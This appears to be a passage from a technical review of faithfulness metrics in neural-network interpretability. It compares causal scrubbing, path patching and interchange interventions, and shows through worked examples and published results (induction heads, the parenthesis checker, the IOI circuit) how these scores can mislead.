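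Making scrubbing as random as possible doesn't necessarily lower a network's score the most, and can even raise it. Redwood Research gives an example in which the network has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, which it can't compute. On easy rounds, it gets 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, so it guesses. On hard rounds, it gets 10 or loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and gets 0. It averages 0.25 points. Under the false hypothesis that it outputs its guess on easy rounds and the *correct* answer on hard ones, scrubbing replaces half of the hard inputs with easy ones on which the network happens to guess the right bit. The average rises to about 2.6. This mismatch alone would count against the hypothesis, but the increase could also hide an omission elsewhere that lowers the score by the same amount.

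### What a percentage means

Researchers usually report a normalised score. For causal scrubbing, Redwood Research uses

loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss),

where the random loss comes from shuffling the correct labels among the network's outputs. A score of 100% means that scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged. But the random loss is worse than that of a cautious guess with no information, so 0% is a very low bar. Suppose a network always gives the right one of two equally common answers a probability of 0.97. Its loss is about 0.03, and the random loss is about 1.77. If scrubbing reduced it to answering "fifty-fifty" every time, its loss would be 0.69, and the hypothesis would still get 62%. Redwood Research itself warns that the percentage, which can be negative or exceed 100%, isn't very meaningful as a fraction.

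For path patching, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues start from the *average unexplained effect*. With x as the base, x′ as the source and d as a distance between outputs, this is

AUE = E[ d( L(x), L with the unimportant paths patched from x′ ) ].

They divide it by the average total effect of replacing the whole input:

proportion explained = 1 − AUE / E[ d( L(x), L(x′) ) ].

Since d is never negative, errors on different inputs can't cancel. This score can also fall below zero, because replacing part of an input sometimes changes the output more than replacing all of it, as happened with A above.

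So 90% on one of these scales isn't comparable with 90% on another, or with an IIA of 90%. A perfect proportion explained means that the output never changed, while a perfect loss recovered means that the average loss didn't change. A perfect IIA means that the output changed whenever H predicted it would, and to the right value.

### Passing by choosing the translation

All of these scores also depend on how the researcher matches H to L. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens to causal abstraction when this choice is unrestricted. In their setup, an invertible function φ first maps each layer's activations to new coordinates, and each variable of H is then assigned its own coordinates. To intervene, a researcher swaps some coordinates, applies the inverse of φ and runs the rest of the network. In distributed alignment search,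 φ is a rotation or something close to it.

If φ can be any invertible function, they prove, every algorithm for a task passes every interchange intervention on every network that solves the task. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- No two inputs give the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, the network can still reach every possible output.
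- The algorithm fits into the network, with one neuron for each variable, in the right order, and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs φ layer by layer. On activations that come from real inputs, it chooses φ so that each coordinate identifies the whole activation and therefore determines the value of every variable of H. A swap creates a combination of coordinates that real inputs don't produce, so the proof can define φ freely there. It makes φ send the combination to an activation from which the network gives the output H would give after the same swap, which builds H's predictions into φ and makes them always correct. There are uncountably many such activations and only countably many combinations, so φ can send each combination to a different activation. In the running example, φ would send the combination of A's coordinate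 from (2, 6, 4) with the rest from (5, 1, 7) to an activation that makes the network output False.

Such a φ might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some, using invertible neural networks. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects are either both "same" or both "different". With linear maps, IIA for the natural algorithm fell sharply in the third layer of a small network, which would suggest that the variables are no longer there. Non-linear maps brought it close to 100% in every layer, and they also reached over 80% on a network with random weights. On the task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, they reached 100% on randomly initialised language models. These models don't meet the theorem's last assumption, and they can't do the task at all, so a map this powerful can evidently learn the task itself.

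The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In a language model with 410 million parameters, IIA under linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training, as a good measure should. Sutter and colleagues find this result suggestive, but they can't formally justify the restriction to linear maps, and some networks may store information non-linearly. They conclude that researchers have no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy.

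Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but don't think it refutes their account. They are inclined to say that a network implements any algorithm that some map recovers, because we can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But not every implementation is a good explanation. For example, a circuit for the same-or-different task might compute whether the first pair match and, separately, the final answer, but never whether the second pair match. We can still recover that value by comparing the two that the circuit does compute, so under a suitable map the circuit implements the algorithm that checks each pair in turn. Many people would object that this isn't how the circuit works. Geiger and colleagues think this objection is about explanation rather than implementation. We want an algorithm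 that predicts what the system will do on new inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that.

They also point out that Sutter and colleagues had trouble learning the maps. That is true for one algorithm, which copies the first object and stayed at about 50%, but the maps for the others were easy to learn. Their argument about new inputs is stronger. When the test sentences contained names that were absent from training, the learned map failed, with low IIA. Ordinary held-out sentences hadn't exposed the problem, so a researcher who wants to catch it has to test on inputs that differ from the training data in a relevant way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, likewise treat a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient to show that the network runs the algorithm.

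Causal scrubbing has no φ to train, but its users have a similar freedom when they rewrite L. For example, they can split a vector into the part along one direction and the remainder, which serves the same purpose as a rotation in distributed alignment search. But Redwood Research accepts any rewriting that computes the same function, including a lookup table. In a more extreme case, if the network never makes a mistake, its loss is always zero, so the researcher may replace the whole graph with the constant 0 and explain that constant instead. An adversary who proposes a second hypothesis may not expose this problem, because Redwood Research doesn't know how to combine two hypotheses that rewrite L in incompatible ways.

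I expect the freedom to train a map to do more harm than the freedom to rewrite a graph. Gradient descent searches for any map that raises interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), while a person usually writes the new graph by hand and others can read it.

### What interchange interventions leave unchecked

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, make the remaining gap precise with a definition. They call H an *interchange abstraction* of L if the condition for causal abstraction holds for the values that L's nodes take when L runs on real inputs. This condition must hold for every base input and every choice of separate groups of H's variables, each with its own source input.

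The restriction excludes several kinds of value. Most vectors that A could hold don't arise on any input, and an edit that adds something to A's activation may well produce one of them. If A′ corresponds to two nodes of L, both take their values from the same source, so the definition doesn't cover a mixture of two sources. A researcher also can't directly set a node to a value that arises only after an earlier intervention, such as the value of R that contains two different serial numbers. Path patching and causal scrubbing can produce such values because they are recursive.

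A perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) establishes even less than an interchange abstraction, because it is measured only on the final output and, in practice, on only a sample of swaps.

The proof by Sutter and colleagues also depends on the restriction to actual inputs. They allow recursive swaps as well, but countably many inputs still give only countably many combinations for φ to map. This counting argument would fail if the test covered every vector a layer could hold.

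## What experiments on known and trained networks found

### Graphs with known answers

To check whether a test gives the right result, a researcher can build L by hand, write down the true H and then deliberately introduce errors into H. One such graph adds four digits in the order ((x₁ + x₂) + x₃) + x₄. The digits can be arranged in 24 orders, each a hypothesis about what the intermediate nodes hold. With 10,000 runs per hypothesis, causal scrubbing gave the true order a mean squared error of 0. The order that starts with x₂ + x₁ also had an error of 0, as it should, because its nodes hold the same values. For the other orders, the error rose with the number of incorrect nodes. Shuffling the labels gave an error of 68.2.

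Suppose that, under H, the first node holds x₁ + x₃. Scrubbing can then replace that node's activation with its activation on any other input that has the same x₁ + x₃, so x₂ can change freely and x₁ can change if x₃ offsets it. But the node actually holds x₁ + x₂, so this one swap adds a mean squared error of about 25.

Scrubbing checks each node of H only by the values it produces. Another hand-built graph compares two digits in several steps, and H replaces them all with a single node that uses a different formula. The two formulas agree on the digits 1 to 9, so the error stays at 0, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels. H isn't false here, but a reader could easily mistake its formula for the one L uses. A more detailed H would remove this ambiguity. For example, an H that spelled out the steps of one sorting algorithm would fail on a network that runs a different one.

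Cancellation is more serious, because it lets through hypotheses that get the output wrong. In the simplest case, the inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11, all equally common, and the right answer is 1 if the two bits differ (XOR). L just returns the first bit, so it is right half the time and its average error is 0.50. H claims that L returns the *second* bit. Scrubbing keeps the second bit and redraws the first, so L's output becomes a coin flip. This is also right half the time, and the measured error was 0.51. The loss on every single input has changed by half a point on average, but the overall average has hardly moved. (The percentage of loss recovered has no meaning here, because shuffled labels also give 0.50 and the formula divides zero by zero.)

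The other case has a network that does better than chance. The inputs are lists of digits followed by a last entry of either 1 or −1, and the right answer is the sum. L adds 2 to the sum by mistake, so its error is always 2. H says that L adds up everything except the last entry. When scrubbing redraws that entry:

- half the time it stays the same, and the error is 2
- a quarter of the time 1 becomes −1, which makes up for the mistake, and the error is 0
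- a quarter of the time −1 becomes 1, and the error is 4.

The average is 2.0 again, against 6.0 for shuffled labels, so H recovers 100% of the loss.

Before any swap, comparing the outputs of L and H on each input shows that both hypotheses are wrong. In the XOR case, the outputs agree only on 00 and 11, half the inputs. In the sum, they never agree, because L's output is always 1 or 3 higher than H's. Adding the 2 to H would still leave the outputs differing by 1 on every input.

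These graphs were designed to make their errors cancel, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Errors can't cancel in a network with zero loss on every input, because no replacement can lower its loss. A language model has some loss on nearly every word, which leaves plenty of room for cancellation.

### Induction under two methods

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If "Dursley" has appeared earlier as "D", "urs", "ley", and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", a good guess for the next token is "ley". Repeating what followed last time is called *induction*. In the simple account, two attention heads do this. A head in the first layer adds the identity of the previous token to each position, so the position of "ley" also records that "urs" came before it. A head in the second layer, the *induction head*, uses this information at the second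 "urs" to find the earlier "ley" and copy it to the output.

An attention head combines queries (what to look for), keys (what each position is matched on) and values (what to copy). The simple account of an induction head is that its queries and values come directly from the tokens, and its keys come only from the previous-token head. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood Research tested this account on a small network with two attention layers of eight heads each. Running the two induction heads on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and a hypothesis is scored by the share of this 0.053 increase that it recovers. The claim about values scored 90% when tested separately, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%, but the three tested together scored only 35%.

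Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested similar hypotheses with path patching. Their network is probably the same one, because it has the same design and its induction heads have the same numbers.

| Hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Path patching |
|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 35% | 28.2% |
| Adds nearby tokens read through other first-layer heads | 62% | 48.6% |
| Allows matches on up to three tokens | 76% | 55.2% |
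| Final version (different in each) | 86% | 73.5% |

The two columns rise together for the first three rows. Redwood Research then left four first-layer heads untouched, which gave 91% but showed little about what those heads do. The 86% comes from testing the more specific claim that three of those heads matter only as if they attended to the current token. Adding a rough rule for when the previous-token head attends elsewhere, for example just after "a" or "an", raised this to 89%.

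Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead looked at the tokens on which patching worsened the model's predictions most. Many were pieces of names, such as "Newport", that had already appeared in the text. They concluded that one of the induction heads also has a cruder behavior, which they call parroting, of raising the probability of any earlier token that tends to recur, whatever came before it. Allowing for this raised the score to 73.5%.

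So the simple account leaves out a lot, whichever method is used. But the scores don't show that scrubbing is more lenient than path patching. Except for the rule about "a" and "an", the scrubbing hypotheses made no claims about what any node computes, and a single other text supplied all the replacements in a run. In effect, both teams were patching paths. The differences lie elsewhere:

- **Data.** Redwood Research counted only predictions after tokens for which induction tends to help, and found that scores drop if all tokens count. The path patching scores cover all tokens.
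- **Metric.** Redwood Research compared average losses, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged the absolute change at each token.
- **Baseline.** Both teams set 0% by giving the induction heads unrelated text, but this changes the average loss by 0.053 on one measure and each token's loss by an average of 0.702 on the other.

Even the 55.2% reported for the three-token hypothesis is uncertain. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the baseline as 0.702 in their text and 0.432 in a table. The same table puts the hypothesis's unexplained effect at 0.244, so the explained share would be 65% with the first baseline or 44% with the second, not 55.2%.

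They also tested that hypothesis on Redwood Research's selection of tokens. The table's figures give 76%, the same as the scrubbing score, but the match looks like a coincidence because the two teams can't have measured loss on the same scale. Unrelated text changed the loss on these tokens by an average of 0.907 in absolute terms. That average can't exceed the sum of the two average losses, which is 0.373 in Redwood Research's results.

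### The parenthesis checker

Redwood Research also scrubbed a network that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. Here the nodes of H did have meanings. Under H, two attention heads check that the string opens with "(" and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Redwood Research reports 88% when H also includes details of how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it includes details for the third, and 72% when it includes both. Testing the last version uses up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

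The 72% score is weaker than it sounds because 0% is again a very low bar, set by the loss of 4.30 with shuffled labels. The network's own loss of 0.0003 sets 100%. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, which is a score of 87%. The scrubbed network had a higher loss, 1.22, because its mistakes were far too confident. It had still kept some real information, since it classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

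A wrong detail could also go unnoticed. The basic claim about the three heads scored 88% before the team added the check on the opening parenthesis and 93% after, but they could not have known from the 88% alone that something was missing.

In one experiment, the hypothesis described the third head's input position by position and scored 77%. The team then made the hypothesis more specific by splitting the input at each position into parts and drawing each part from a different string. More replacements should have lowered the score, but it rose to 84%. Strings that pass the check at some position can still carry a trace of imbalance there, and with up to 40 positions drawn separately, one trace is often enough to change the answer. The score rose because mixing parts from several strings diluted these traces. The team didn't accept this as an improvement, because the same hypothesis also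 permits drawing the parts together, which gives 77% again.

### What the authors made of the numbers

A few months after publication, a co-author commented on the Redwood Research post about causal scrubbing that it had been a mistake to think they knew how to interpret the scores, adding, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The co-author said a score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically right. With scores as low as these, it was plausible either that the explanations were good enough for alignment work or that they were so incomplete as to be useless. The co-author proposed using the score to find explanations but judging them by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

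In a later review, Buck Shlegeris still thought the metric was the most reasonable one available, but considered the work's main product to be negative results about interpretability, which had led Redwood Research to give up that line of research within months. In Shlegeris's view, nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy, so measuring faithfulness no longer seemed very important. Few people had built on causal scrubbing, and Shlegeris suspected this was because it is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad.

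A colleague agreed that low scores had put people off the method, but replied that it had found some uses. The colleague had used it to check published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and the explanations held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. These networks were all small, so the examples don't really contradict Shlegeris.

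### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, and it has been tested more than any other circuit. They measured the *logit difference*, which is how much higher the network scores the right name than the wrong one. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, 87% of the difference remained.

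Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later ran causal scrubbing on it at Redwood Research. The first version of the hypothesis allowed the simpler layers between attention heads to carry information along any path in the circuit, and kept 50% of the logit difference. A stricter version, which allowed only direct connections between heads inside the circuit, kept 22%. The scores varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. But with 100 sentences, the averages are uncertain by only about 6 points, which is too little to explain the gap from 87%.

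This is close to a direct comparison because the two tests were applied to the same circuit in the same network, although neither compares L with the output of an H. Variengien gives two reasons for the gap. First, replacing activations with those from another sentence does more damage here than replacing them with averages. Second, scrubbing selects paths rather than nodes, so a head late in the circuit no longer benefits from everything that an earlier head computed correctly. Variengien thought the explanation was worse than the 87% had suggested, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims.

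Much smaller changes to a test can move the score as well. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the original test of the same circuit one choice at a time:

- Replacing the values on individual connections, instead of whole nodes, raised the score substantially.
- Using activations from another sentence instead of averages lowered it, though for connections the difference wasn't statistically significant.
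- Making replacements at every token, and not just where the circuit's description calls for them, lowered it.
- Computing the average activations from more sentences raised it.

The version closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed replaces connections at specific tokens. Its median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit alone gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the whole network does. Miller and colleagues point out that such a score would have reduced confidence in the circuit and might have led its discoverers to include different connections.

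A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after computing percentages. Suppose the logit difference falls from 4 in the full network to 2 in the circuit on one sentence, and rises from 0.5 to 1 on another. Averaging first gives 1.5 out of 2.25, or 67%. Taking the percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and averaging last gives their circuit substantially higher scores. The percentages for individual sentences also vary widely, with a few in the tens of thousands. The circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual sentences, which is cancellation in a trained network, or something very like it.

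Miller and colleagues left out treeified graphs because of the cost, but they explain how their tests relate to causal scrubbing. Without the requirement to explain what each node does, scrubbing becomes path patching as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define it. Patching only one connection at a time then gives edge patching, which is what Wang and colleagues used to find the circuit. (Historically, the simplest version came first.)

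They also tested tiny transformers that a compiler builds from a short program, so the correct answer is known. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information and breaks the network, so a researcher who tests that way has to include the connection in the circuit. A researcher who instead replaces its value with one from another input can leave it out, because the value stays the same. Earlier work had searched with the second kind of test but compared the results with the circuit defined by the first, and its three search algorithms seemed to fail. When the results were compared with the circuit defined by the second test, and two of the algorithms were adapted to score connections instead of nodes, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. The "true circuit" therefore depends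 on the replacement used to test it, even when the whole program is known.

### Benchmarks and error bars

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark with four tasks and four language models of up to 8 billion parameters. It fixes the source of replacement activations for every input, so that everyone uses the same ones, and scores circuits and causal variables separately.

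For a circuit C, the starting point is

f(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(L) − m(∅) ),

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. The benchmark doesn't score a single circuit. It asks a method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and plots f against size k. Two areas then summarise the curve:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ | 1 − f(Cₖ) | dk.

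CPR is higher when a method finds the parts that help with the task. CMD measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the whole network's, so harmful parts count too, and 0 is ideal. A circuit with f = 1.3 raises CPR but makes CMD worse. Mueller and colleagues argue that earlier work used "faithfulness" for both. This explains some of the confusion over whether scores above 100% are good.

The track for causal variables uses interchange interventions to check whether a method has found where the network stores a variable of H. Distributed alignment search, which learns from H's predictions, did best. Sparse autoencoders, a popular method, split activations into simpler features without using H's predictions, and these features did no better than individual neurons. The hidden test set for the sentence task uses names absent from the public data. Unfamiliar names also revealed that the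 maps of Sutter and colleagues were too flexible.

A benchmark makes scores comparable, but a researcher still needs to know how far to trust a number from a finite sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats each score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, and puts a guaranteed interval around it. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version needs

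n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests to get within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, that is 738 tests for a margin of 5 percentage points and about 18,400 for 1 point.

This formula assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance. In practice, people watch the results come in, stop when they look good, or look for failures. Asiaee therefore gives intervals that stay valid however often someone checks the results, and a way to concentrate tests on likely failures without changing the average being estimated. A version that adapts to the variance in the results needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments. On circuits in GPT-2 small, some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

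The guarantee requires a score with limits, so for activation patching Asiaee counts anything below 0% as 0% and anything above 100% as 100%. If half the sentences score 0% and half score 200%, the ordinary average is a perfect 100%, while the clipped average is 50%. Clipping removes this one kind of cancellation, but the guarantee then applies to a different number from the one most papers report.

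The intervals also depend on which interventions the researcher samples. Swapping each variable of H with probability 0.1 tests a weaker claim than swapping each with probability 0.5, and a certificate for the first does not cover the second. An interval also can't correct for a score that measures the wrong thing. In the XOR example, 10,000 runs give a margin of about 0.014, so the measured 0.51 is compatible with 0.50. More runs would only make it more certain that the false hypothesis leaves the average error unchanged.
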